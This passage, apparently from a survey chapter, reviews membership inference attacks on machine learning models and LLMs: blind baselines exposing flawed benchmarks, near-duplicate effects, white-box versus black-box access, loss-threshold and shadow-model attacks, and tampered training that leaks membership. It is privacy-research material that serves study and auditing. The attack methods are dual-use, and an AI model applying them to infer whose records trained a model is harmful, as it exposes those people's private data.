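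Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight such datasets with "blind" attacks, which don't use the model being attacked. For WikiMIA, they extracted the dates mentioned in each text and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. At a false positive rate of 5%, this found 52.3% of members, more than the best attack result they found in the literature. A classifier they trained on word counts alone found 94.7%, an advantage of about 0.90.

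The table gives their results for all eight. Some results use the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Dataset | Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia events before 2017; from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorized; books first published from 2023 | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
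| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia before March 2020; after August 2023 | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers before July 2020; August 2020 | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers before March 2023; March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, month against month | February 2023; March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions; captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
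| Project Gutenberg | Old books added online before February 2019; after | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Several of these margins are tiny, but when a blind attack beats a published one, the published score is not evidence that the published attack detected membership, since an attack could get that score by telling old text from new. The published attack may still have detected some trace of membership.

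Some of these datasets' creators had tried to remove the difference, with limited success. In the Gutenberg set, members and non-members are all books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the front of its files, including whether a link ended in .htm or .html, and the blind attack used these changes. When Das and colleagues applied the attack to the text of the books alone, it still found 16.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The two sets of arXiv papers are only one month apart, but GPT-4 came out in the second month, and papers from that month were about 25 times as likely to contain its name or a formatting term from a computer vision conference with a March deadline. LAION-MI's creators had selected captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but a few members still contained Russian letters or unusual spaces, which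 the translation program almost never produced.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, independently reached the same conclusion. Their word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA, and at least about 0.6 on every dataset they tested that was assembled after a model's release. They counted at least ten new attack methods evaluated on such datasets. *FiMMIA* (2025) ran model-free baselines on more recent text and image benchmarks and still found severe shifts in most of them.

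### Random splits, and how filtering spoils them

Some developers do publish a random split. The Pile, a large public collection of text, has its own test set, and several open models were trained only on the rest. On seven parts of the Pile, Meeus and colleagues' word-counting classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance level.

However, these splits contain many partial repeats. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia test texts also occur in the training texts, as do 76.9% of those in code from GitHub. MIMIR, a benchmark built from the Pile, therefore leaves out non-members that overlap too much with the training data. This extends the exclusion rule from exact copies to partial ones, and it has the effect that Yeom and colleagues warned about. In the strictest version of MIMIR, which drops any non-member that shares more than 20% of its seven-word sequences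 with the training data, the word-counting classifier's AUC rises to 0.73 on arXiv papers, 0.78 on medical papers and 0.86 on GitHub code. In a looser version, the AUC stays near 0.5 on most parts but is still 0.68 on GitHub. Because so much code repeats, the files that survive the filter are mostly unusual ones, which a classifier can recognize without using a model.

Wang and colleagues explain why cleaning the training and test sets separately does not help. Suppose a rare document occurs twice in a collection. If both copies land in the training set, the developer's cleaning removes one. If both land in the test set, and the cleaning only compares test documents with training documents, both stay, so the two sets follow different distributions. To avoid this, a developer would have to remove duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, which nobody can do for a model that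 already exists.

They avoided this problem by using the order of training. Developers shuffle the training data, so the texts used before a given training step have the same distribution as those used after it. If the developer saved a copy of the model at that step, the earlier texts are its members and the later ones its non-members. For the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile for 143,000 steps, Wang and colleagues used the copies saved at step 97,000. Their blind classifiers scored AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks, run against models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, scored between 0.487 and 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013. One of the six, Min-K%++, had earlier reached an AUC of 0.84 on WikiMIA.

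These models are small, and the attacks use little compute. Wang and colleagues point out that attacks that use more compute to train many reference models have since succeeded against language models. Their benchmark therefore undermines most of the earlier evidence of leakage from pretraining, but it does not show that pretraining leaks nothing.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead matched members to non-members. They took non-members that overlapped little with the training data of the OLMo 2 models, then searched that data for members with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. Blind classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.50. The best of 18 attacks reached only 0.68, and much of that came from collections of math exercises, on which the more effective attacks averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 elsewhere.

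Replacing the matched members with random ones, while keeping the same non-members, moved the AUCs of some attacks by as much as 0.42, in unpredictable directions. On a set of web pages about mathematics, an attack that uses the model's loss gained 0.29, while an attack that divides the loss by the text's compressed size lost 0.31. A mismatched benchmark can therefore hide a leak or create the appearance of one. The matched version also differs slightly from the game of Yeom and colleagues, because its members are selected to resemble a filtered set of non-members, so its scores describe those texts rather than an average training record.

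### When the difference is real

The differences between the two groups described so far were experimenters' mistakes, but Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, argue that such differences often exist in the real world. For example, a hospital trains on its own patients, and an attacker's other candidates come from elsewhere. They built training sets from one health region or hospital, from one researcher's version of a census, or from one cluster of similar records, and took the non-members from the rest. Standard attacks, which had no information about these differences, did significantly better than on random splits. With artificial clusters, the attacks could become perfect, even against models trained with differential privacy. Humphries and colleagues conclude that experiments with independent draws underestimate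 what attackers can do.

These attacks do query the model, but the information they get from it may be about what kind of patient the hospital treats, since a model trained at one hospital can also fit that hospital's other patients better. Salem and colleagues prove that this version of the game combines membership inference with property inference, which means learning about the training data as a whole. One could separate the two by running the attack on patients of the same hospital who were not in the training set. If the attack labels them as members too, it is detecting the hospital rather than the record. Such an attack may be good enough for someone who only wants a list of likely patients, but leaving one patient out of the training set would not protect that patient from it.

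### Absent records with close copies in the training set

Even with a random split from a single distribution, it is unclear what it means for a record to be outside the training set. News agencies sell one article to many papers, and each paper makes small edits. A model may have trained on five papers' versions of an article but not on a sixth.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, distinguish whether the exact record is in the training set from whether close copies of it are. The usual test mixes the two. An auditor normally compares a model trained on the record with a model trained on neither the record nor its copies, and sets a threshold that gives, for example, 1% false positives for the second model. That threshold doesn't guarantee any limit on false positives when the record is absent but its copies are present.

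Researchers took 200 groups of near-identical articles from a news collection and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model 128 times, choosing at random each time whether to include each exact record. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, LiRA wrongly classified 99.7% of the absent records whose copies were present as members. A simpler attack, which used one loss threshold for all records and was set for 5% false positives, wrongly flagged 88% of absent records with copies but 1.2% of those without. On Wikipedia text, close copies raised LiRA's false positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

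Removing duplicates before training did not stop the membership test from flagging absent records. Liu and colleagues ran a standard deduplication program, which removes texts that are more than 80% similar, and trained again. A test calibrated to a 5% false positive rate still flagged about 92% of absent records whose surviving copies were 50% to 70% similar. When the copies were paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original, it flagged about 10%.

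The type of model affects what can still be detected. The table shows AUCs for an image classifier and for the language model trained on news.

| What the attack has to tell apart | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Record present or absent, no copies | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Copies present or absent, no record | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Record present or absent, copies present | 0.52 | 0.75 |

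The image classifier learns nearly everything from the copies that it would have learned from the record, so adding the record barely changes the model. A language model learns to predict the exact sequence of words, and each further exposure leaves some trace. To check that the difference was not due to comparing images with text, Liu and colleagues trained the same language model on the same news items for both tasks, with paraphrases as the copies. The AUC in the third comparison was 0.53 when the model learned to classify the items and 1.00 when it learned to predict their words.

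An auditor who knew all the copies could include them in the reference models' training data and set a correct threshold. In one experiment with eight copies per record, an auditor who knew of one copy had a false positive rate of 70% instead of the intended 5%, and needed to know of four to bring it down to 6%. Nobody can list every reprint on the web, so Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report only that the model was trained on closely related text, without ruling on whether it was trained on the exact record.

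The game of Yeom and colleagues handles near-duplicates better than such audits do. Its non-members come from all of D, so they have close copies in S as often as fresh records do, and an adversary who knows D can allow for this. Suppose one fresh record in ten has copies in S and the error rates match those of the news experiment. A threshold set for 1% false positives then gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%, which lowers the advantage. If the challenger discarded the records with copies to keep the label "out" unambiguous, the measured false positive rate would return to 1%, but the remaining non-members would be the unusual ones, and the adversary could start to recognize them without the model.

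## What full access to the model gives the adversary

In the game of Yeom and colleagues, the challenger gives the adversary the model. If the clinic's model is a neural network, the adversary gets its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect) and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. The adversary also has the training algorithm, D, n and the challenge record z, all described earlier. It has unlimited computing time, so it can train as many models of its own as it likes.

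The adversary does not get the rest of the training set, the seed that fixed the trainer's random choices, or any checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), though each would help. For example, with checkpoints from just before and just after a training step, the adversary could test whether the parameters moved the way z would have moved them.

Withholding the seed protects less than it seems to, because the adversary has unlimited computing time. Suppose training takes all its randomness from a 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. The adversary could run the algorithm on every possible training set with every seed, and keep the runs that reproduce the clinic's parameters exactly. If the network has a million parameters, a wrong training set is unlikely to match them all by chance, so usually only the true one would remain. No real attacker could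 finish this search, even for a tiny clinic. But because the adversary in the game could, the best possible advantage against an ordinary large network may be close to the maximum even when every known attack does badly.

Yeom and colleagues do not distinguish between white-box access, which includes the model's internal structure, and black-box access, which allows only queries. The attacks they present with the game only query the model. Salem and colleagues write the same game with the model itself as an input to the adversary, which is how they define white-box access. In a black-box game, the adversary receives an oracle, a procedure that takes an input and returns the model's output. The oracle may return a confidence for every label or only the top label, and it may stop answering after a fixed number of queries. Salem and colleagues also describe grey-box access, in which the adversary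 knows, for instance, the architecture or the public model that the clinic started from, but not the final parameters.

The two papers are compatible. An attack that only queries the model also works for someone who has the model file, but a claim about every adversary who receives the model must also cover those who inspect its internals.

### Why a claim against this adversary covers weaker ones

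A game is p-resilient if every adversary has an advantage below p. If the white-box game is p-resilient, any attack that only queries the model also has an advantage below p, because a white-box adversary can compute the model's outputs from the file, run the same attack and make the same guess in every round. The same argument covers attackers who don't know D, see only the top label or have limited computing time. A clinic that proves a white-box bound can therefore apply it to a web service running the same model.

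The converse fails, as the coin-flip pipeline shows. Its model is K, the sum of n fair coin flips, and for n = 2 the best advantage is 1/4. Suppose the clinic keeps K on a server that reports only whether K is even. Any single flip is independent of that report, because the other flip is equally likely to make the sum even or odd. The best black-box advantage is therefore 0, but it rises to 1/4 if someone steals the file containing K. Some real models have a much larger gap. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which predicts by looking up the most similar past patients, stores its training table as part of the model.

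Restricting access doesn't always reduce the leak. If the server instead reports whether ones or zeros are in the majority, or that they tie, the black-box adversary also reaches 1/4, because the best adversary who knows K uses only this information. Parameters help only if they contain evidence about z that the outputs lack. Researchers disagree about whether the parameters of neural networks contain such evidence.

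### The argument that the loss is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that parameters add nothing once the adversary can obtain the model's loss. Their proof starts from an assumption about how likely training is to produce each possible model. Write θ for the parameters and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on record z. Given training records z_1 to z_n, they assume that the probability density of θ is proportional to

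exp(−[ℓ(θ, z_1) + … + ℓ(θ, z_n)] / T).

The temperature T controls how random training is. When T is close to 0, training almost always returns the model with the lowest total loss. A larger T makes training more likely to return models with higher loss.

Now hold the other training records fixed, and let p(θ) be the density of models trained on those records alone. Adding z to the training set multiplies the density at each θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T). The result must then be rescaled so that the total probability is 1, which gives

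p(θ) · exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T) / C(z),

where C(z) is the average of exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) over models t drawn from p. To judge whether z was in the training set, the adversary divides this density by p(θ), the density without z. The factor p(θ) cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T, with τ(z) = −T · log C(z).

With a fair coin, the best guess is therefore "member" when the loss is below τ(z) and "non-member" when it is above. The threshold τ(z) is roughly the loss that z typically has under models trained without it, so an easy record needs a lower loss to count as a likely member. If T = 1, τ(z) = 0.9 and the model's loss on z is 0.2, the log-odds of membership are 0.7, which means odds of about 2 to 1.

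The argument depends on p(θ) cancelling. If two models have the same loss on z, adding z to the training set changes their probabilities by the same factor, so their internal differences are no evidence about whether z was included. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks can do as well as white-box ones, and suggest that this may be why they knew of no white-box attack that beat the best loss-based attacks.

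The adversary doesn't know the other training records, so it has to average over what they might have been. The model's losses on other possible records are evidence about which ones were used, so a strictly optimal adversary might also query the model on records other than z. Under the assumption, it would still need only losses. The result also requires access to the loss, which a service that returns only a label does not provide.

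### The reply from how networks are trained

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumed distribution. Most neural networks are trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on a small random batch of records. The exponential formula suits a variant of SGD that adds carefully designed noise and shrinks its steps toward zero. Ordinary SGD adds no such noise, and its steps stay large enough to affect the distribution of the parameters.

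Suri and colleagues use earlier theory about SGD with a fixed step size to derive a distribution that depends on the training loss, its gradient and its Hessian. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the Hessian is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suri and colleagues conclude that optimal membership inference needs white-box access, because calculating the gradient and Hessian requires the model's parameters.

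The derivation by Suri and colleagues assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the point where training settles, that training has run long enough to settle there, and that removing one record leaves the Hessian and the lowest achievable loss unchanged. They expect the last assumption to hold for large training sets unless the record is an outlier, and outliers are often the records most at risk. Their paper undermines the claim that the loss is always enough, but they say it remains unclear how much better the best white-box attack is than the best black-box one.

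The theory leads to the Inverse Hessian Attack (IHA). When training settles, the gradients of the training records nearly cancel, since otherwise a small change to the parameters would still lower the average loss. The gradients of the other records therefore add up to roughly the opposite of z's gradient if z was in the training set, and to roughly zero if it was not. An adversary who has the parameters and all the other training records can compute this sum and check which case holds. IHA does this after rescaling the gradients with the inverse of the Hessian, and also uses the loss and the size of z's own rescaled gradient.

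Suri and colleagues compared it with LiRA, which is a black-box attack, and with an attack that uses only the loss.

| Dataset | AUC, loss only | AUC, LiRA | AUC, IHA | TPR at 1% FPR, LiRA | TPR at 1% FPR, IHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 3.0% | 4.1% |

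IHA trains no shadow models, whereas LiRA used 127 for each target. But the networks were small, with at most 32 hidden neurons, because IHA uses the Hessian, which has a row and a column for every parameter. On a larger network trained on a smaller set of shopping records, IHA's AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.84 for LiRA. Adjusting a numerical constant raised IHA's AUC to 0.77.

IHA also needs every other training record, which the game withholds. On the smaller shopping dataset, with the tiny network, its AUC was 0.79 with all of those records, 0.73 with 90% of them and 0.58 with 20%. LiRA had an AUC of 0.74 without any of them. With 80% of the records, IHA had a lower AUC than LiRA and a lower true positive rate at both low false positive rates tested. Most of IHA's power comes from comparing z with the rest of the training set, since the part of its score that measures only z's own rescaled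 gradient had an AUC of 0.591, hardly better than the 0.589 of the plain loss.

Suri and colleagues tried to separate the value of the parameters from that of knowing the other records. They ran a black-box attack that trains 100 models on everything except z and compares their losses on z with the target's. Its AUC was 0.737, against 0.791 for IHA, and they attribute most of the difference to the parameters. However, LiRA scored 0.767 in the same comparison. An attacker who knows the other records can ignore them and run LiRA, so the fair black-box baseline is at least 0.767, and access to the parameters may add as little as 0.024 to the AUC.

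They present IHA as a tool for auditors, who can have the whole training set, and say that the comparison with LiRA does not show that it is a better attack for an adversary. Their experiments are good evidence that parameters help someone who already has nearly all the data, but provide much less evidence about the adversary in this game.

### Attacks that look inside

*Stolen Memories* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2019) presents a white-box attack for a game close to that of Yeom and colleagues. An earlier white-box attack by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr needed a large part of the target model's training data. Leino and Fredrikson's attacker has none of that data, only other records from the same population.

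Their attack looks for features that a model relies on only because of a coincidence in its training data. In one example, the training data for a face-recognition network included a photograph of Tony Blair in front of a pink background. The network identified him by the background in that photograph, but by his face in test photographs. An attacker who sees only the output "Tony Blair" would miss this difference.

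To find such features, the attacker trains a comparison model and looks for features that the target weights differently. Two networks generally don't learn the same internal features in the same places, so their parameters can't be compared directly. Leino and Fredrikson therefore keep the target's lower layers and train a replacement for the layers above them, so that the comparison uses the target's features.

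On eight of nine datasets, at least one version of their white-box attack was more accurate than an early shadow-model attack. On handwritten digits, where the target's accuracy was only 1.1 percentage points lower on new images than on training images, the better version had an advantage of 0.15, against about 0.01 for the shadow-model attack. On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the advantages were 0.74 for the better version and 0.69 for the shadow-model attack. These comparisons predate LiRA, so they don't show that white-box attacks beat the best black-box attack now available.

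*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) presents a more recent attack. It relies on a theoretical result about certain networks that classify all their training records correctly. As training continues, the direction of the parameter vector approaches that of a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training record, and only records near the boundary between two classes have weights above zero. ImpMIA computes a gradient for each record in a pool of candidates and searches for the weights that best reproduce the model's parameters. A large weight suggests that the record was a member.

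The attack needs no shadow models and no knowledge of the training settings. But it needs a pool that contains at least part of the training set, whereas the adversary in the game gets one record. Golbari and colleagues tested the attack on image classifiers trained on 25,000 pictures. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.01%. It first lists attackers who know the training settings and data distribution, then attackers who don't know either of these or what share of the pool are members.

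| Dataset | LiRA, setup known | ImpMIA, setup known | LiRA, setup unknown | ImpMIA, setup unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 14.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 7.6% | 3.7% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

The adversary in the game knows the training algorithm and D, so the relevant columns are those with a known setup, where the black-box attack easily does best. ImpMIA's success in the other setting is harder to interpret because 50,000 of the 55,000 non-members in that pool came from other image collections, so an attack could do better by recognizing the kind of picture. On CIFAR-10, a simple attack based on the size of the gradient had an AUC of 0.61 when members and non-members came from the same source and 0.81 in the mixed pool. ImpMIA's own AUC also rose, from 0.71 to 0.81, even though the attacker knew less.

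When the attacker knows the training setup, attacks that use these classifiers' parameters have not yet outperformed LiRA, which trains many models to imitate the target. This does not prove that the parameters are useless, since a white-box adversary can run LiRA too.

*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) attacks language models using their attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes a text. The attack measures how these weights change from layer to layer, and how they shift when some words are dropped or replaced or an unrelated passage is put in front. A small classifier then learns to separate members from non-members. On short WikiMIA passages, the attack reached an AUC of 0.996 against a 13-billion-parameter Llama model and found 87.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate.

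As the previous section described, a word-counting classifier does almost as well on WikiMIA without using the target model. AttenMIA's classifier can learn the same differences in wording, because attention weights depend on the text as well as on what the model memorized. On MIMIR, its AUC was at least 0.99 for GitHub code but between 0.66 and 0.71 for general web pages, and filtering also made non-members easiest to recognize in code. Training the same classifier on attention weights from a model that had seen none of the texts would test this. If the classifier still distinguished members from non-members, it would be detecting the kind of text, since that model could not have memorized any of them.

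Besides access to the model, the attack needs labeled members to train its classifier. Zaree and colleagues say that their attacker does not have the original training data, but in each run they trained the classifier on four fifths of the labeled benchmark and tested it on the rest. The adversary in the game has no such labels for the target model and would have to train the classifier on shadow models, which takes a great deal of compute for a large language model.

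### When an attacker has the file

Anyone who downloads the published parameters of an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Salem and colleagues note that malicious users can also inspect models that run on their own devices. Leino and Fredrikson point out that a security breach could expose a model that its owner meant to keep private.

An attacker may also reconstruct a model by querying it many times. Salem and colleagues treat a successful reconstruction as a change from black-box to white-box access, which is right if the attacker recovers the actual parameters. A copy that only imitates the outputs may lack the internal traces that a white-box attack relies on.

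A clinic that runs a web service can limit queries, hide confidence values or shut the service down. Once it gives the model file to other hospitals, it loses these controls, and anyone with a copy can try attacks invented years later. A bound that holds only against black-box attackers is therefore a poor basis for deciding to publish the model. Even a clinic that never releases the file can use white-box attacks in its own audits. Leino and Fredrikson recommend this because white-box attacks give a more conservative estimate of the threat.

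Outside attackers usually have much less access to commercial language models. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) notes that white-box assumptions are rarely realistic for these services, and that many don't even return word probabilities. The attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates those probabilities from the returned text alone. Across GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, it found an average of 42% of members at a 5% false positive rate. Outsiders have to infer which texts these models trained on, so this result, too, may partly reflect differences between two kinds of text rather than membership.

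## Guessing from the loss: attacks and their link to overfitting

Training lowers a model's loss on the records in S, so a low loss on the challenge record is evidence that it came from S. Yeom and colleagues use this observation to build two attacks. Each queries the model once, ignores its parameters, and is simple enough that we can calculate its advantage exactly.

### The bounded-loss adversary

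Suppose the loss never exceeds some number B. The adversary queries the model with the features x and computes the loss ℓ of the prediction against the label y. It answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B and "member" otherwise. With the 0–1 loss, B is 1, so the adversary is deterministic and answers "member" exactly when the model's prediction is correct.

The advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Each of these is 1 minus the chance of the verdict "non-member", so

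advantage = Pr["non-member" | b = 1] − Pr["non-member" | b = 0].

For a record with loss ℓ, the chance of that verdict is ℓ/B. Averaged over training sets, records and any randomness in training, it is the average loss divided by B. When b = 1 this is the average loss on fresh draws from D, and when b = 0 it is the average loss on training records. Hence

advantage = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B,

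which is the generalization gap divided by B.

Suppose the clinic's model predicts whether a drug will work, with 100% accuracy on past patients and 80% on new ones. The adversary labels every member a member, along with 80% of non-members. Its advantage is 0.20, and it is right in 60% of rounds. A person the model misclassifies is certainly not in the training set. A correct prediction multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.25, so the attack never proves that anyone was in the training set.

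The best adversary does at least as well as this one, so the gap divided by B is a lower bound on what the pipeline leaks. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage. The clinic can estimate the bound from its ordinary accuracy tests without running an attack.

The bound can be very weak when B is large. Suppose the clinic's model predicts a dose between 0 and 100 mg, and the loss is the squared error, which can reach 10,000. If the average loss is 25 on training patients and 100 on new ones, the advantage is 75/10,000, or 0.0075. Yet the typical error is 5 mg on training patients and 10 mg on new ones, and a better attack can use that difference.

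### A threshold for numerical predictions

The threshold adversary computes the error e = y − prediction and asks whether members or non-members are more likely to have an error of that size. Yeom and colleagues analyze the case in which errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_S for members and σ_D for non-members, where σ_D is larger. The members' density is higher near zero and the non-members' density is higher far from it. They cross where

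(1/σ_S) · exp(−e²/2σ_S²) = (1/σ_D) · exp(−e²/2σ_D²).

Write r for the ratio σ_D/σ_S. Taking logarithms and solving for e gives the crossing points

e = ± σ_D · √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)).

The adversary says "member" when the error lies between them. Its advantage is the probability that a member's error falls in this range minus the same probability for a non-member:

advantage = erf(r·√(ln r / (r² − 1))) − erf(√(ln r / (r² − 1))).

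Here erf is the error function, and erf(x/√2) is the probability that a normal variable lies within x standard deviations of its mean. The advantage depends only on r, so it is the same whether the clinic records doses in milligrams or grams.

In the dose example, σ_S is 5 mg, σ_D is 10 mg and r is 2. The curves cross at about 6.8 mg. About 83% of members and 50% of non-members have an error smaller than that, so the advantage is about 0.32. The bounded-loss adversary has an advantage of 0.0075 on the same model. The formula gives about 0.05 when r is 1.1, 0.65 when r is 5, and 0.80 when r is 10. If the errors are normal, no adversary who uses only the error can do better, because this advantage is the total variation distance between the two error distributions.

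Clinics often publish only one standard error for a model. An adversary who knows only σ_S can use it as the threshold, since the crossing points approach ±σ_S as r approaches 1. With r = 2, this still gives an advantage of 0.30. The advantage stays below 0.68 however badly the model overfits, because 32% of members fall outside the threshold. An adversary who knows the training algorithm can avoid this limit by training its own models and measuring both standard deviations.

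Aubinais and colleagues show that if the label is a continuous quantity, the adversary's best advantage approaches 1 as training drives the loss on the training records toward zero. The adversary says "member" only if the loss is below a tiny threshold. Nearly all members pass, but a new patient passes only if the model happens to predict the dose almost exactly, and the chance of that shrinks to zero with the threshold. In linear regression with more features than records, the model can fit every training label exactly, and the best advantage is 1. This holds even if the model's errors on new patients are medically trivial. In a simulation with a neural network, every training record eventually had a loss below one millionth, while almost no new record did.

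### One query against many shadow models

Yeom and colleagues tested the threshold adversary on gene measurements from rat eyes, warfarin doses for 4,819 patients, and ratings of one film by 2,416 Netflix users. They trained regression models and decision trees that overfitted to different degrees, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data. When the adversary knew both standard deviations, its advantage closely matched the formula. When it knew only σ_S, it did much better than predicted, and sometimes better than an adversary who knew both. Far more training errors were at or near zero than in a normal distribution, especially for decision trees, so a threshold closer to zero worked better than the formula's.

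They then attacked convolutional neural networks, a type commonly used for images. The adversary made one query and compared the loss with the average training loss, which developers often publish. Yeom and colleagues compared the results with those of Shokri and colleagues, whose attack requires much more work:

1. Collect or generate records like the target's training data, and train several shadow models on parts of them.
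2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records. Label the outputs "in" and "out".
3. Train a classifier to predict these labels from the model's confidence values, with a separate classifier for each class of record.
4. Query the target model with the challenge record and give the output to the classifier.

The attacker does not always need real data. Shokri and colleagues also made artificial shopping records by changing random entries until the target model classified the result with enough confidence. Against a model trained on Google's prediction service, the attack had a precision of 0.90 with these records and 0.94 with real ones. But it found only 53% of members instead of 99%, because the search produced few high-confidence records for rare classes.

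The table compares the two attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photographs in 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Both attacks found over 99% of members. With a true positive rate near 1 and equal numbers of members and non-members, the advantage is about 2 − 1/precision.

| Dataset | Precision, one query | Advantage, one query | Precision, shadow models | Advantage, shadow models |
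|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.505 | 0.02 | 0.517 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.694 | 0.56 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.61–0.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.86 | above 0.99 | about 0.99 |

Yeom and colleagues describe the precision of their one-query attack as only slightly lower than that of the shadow-model attack. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 their attack wrongly flags about 14% of non-members, while the shadow-model attack flags at most 1%. If one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 7% of the one-query attack's "member" predictions would be right, compared with about half of the shadow-model attack's. Each group trained its own target models, which may explain some of the difference.

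Shokri and colleagues' results show how much more a model can leak than its accuracy gap suggests. All the models in the next table come from Google's service. The third column gives the precision the bounded-loss adversary would have, calculated from each model's training and test accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap | Precision, right or wrong only | Precision, shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
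| Texas hospital stays | 0.151 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Shopping, 20 classes | 0.219 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Shopping, 50 classes | 0.307 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Places visited | 0.327 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Shopping, 100 classes | 0.340 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The model of places visited has a slightly larger gap than the shopping model with 50 classes, but it leaks much less. The type of model also affects leakage. On the shopping data with 100 classes, two models from Amazon's service had gaps of 0.47 and 0.50, both larger than the gap of Google's model, but the median precision of the attack against them was only 0.74 and 0.84. Shokri and colleagues conclude that overfitting is an important cause of leakage but not the only one.

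Most of the extra evidence comes from the confidence values. When Shokri and colleagues made another shopping model return only its top label, their attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.99. The bounded-loss adversary would get the same results against a model with 99% training accuracy and the 66% test accuracy they report. Without confidence values, their attack seems to have learned little more than to check whether the model's prediction was right.

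They also tried regularization, which penalizes large parameters to reduce overfitting. A moderate penalty raised this model's test accuracy from 66% to 72% and lowered the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. A stronger penalty lowered the attack's accuracy to 53%, close to guessing, but also reduced test accuracy to 63%.

### Leakage without overfitting

A zero generalization gap means only that the bounded-loss adversary has no advantage. Suppose a model has a loss of exactly 0.5 on every training record, and a loss of 0 on half of new records and 1 on the other half. The average loss is 0.5 in both groups, so the gap is zero, but an adversary who sees a record's loss can tell with certainty whether the record was in the training set. No ordinary training algorithm behaves like this, but the example shows that equal average losses don't rule out a leak.

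Yeom and colleagues prove a much stronger result for stable training algorithms, meaning those for which replacing a single training record changes the loss on that record very little on average. Such an algorithm has a small generalization gap, because the gap equals this average change. If the loss is bounded, there are finitely many possible records, and the features determine the label, then someone can alter the algorithm so that a cooperating adversary identifies members almost perfectly. The adversary's advantage can be made as close as desired to 1 − μ, the chance that a fresh draw is not already in S. The altered algorithm remains nearly as stable as the original, and tests on ordinary records would reveal little, because the model behaves differently only on inputs that D almost never produces.

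In their experiments with neural networks, the alteration reduced accuracy by 0.014 on MNIST, 0.047 on CIFAR-10 and 0.031 on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were large enough, the advantage was at least 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100. It was this high both for the larger MNIST networks, which had a gap below 0.02, and for the larger CIFAR-100 networks, which had a gap of at least 0.8. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (2024) also reports high leakage with little loss of accuracy.

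This matters to a clinic that trains its model with someone else's software, because a good test score does not rule out tampering. It is much weaker evidence about software that nobody has tampered with. Dionysiou and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought*, reviewed published attacks and found that most reported high success only against overfitted models. Those that did well against models that generalize well needed extra knowledge of the model or its data, or had other serious limitations. But the adversary in the game of Yeom and colleagues has such knowledge, so these limitations are less reassuring there than against an outsider with a few queries.

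### Robust training and the distance to the boundary

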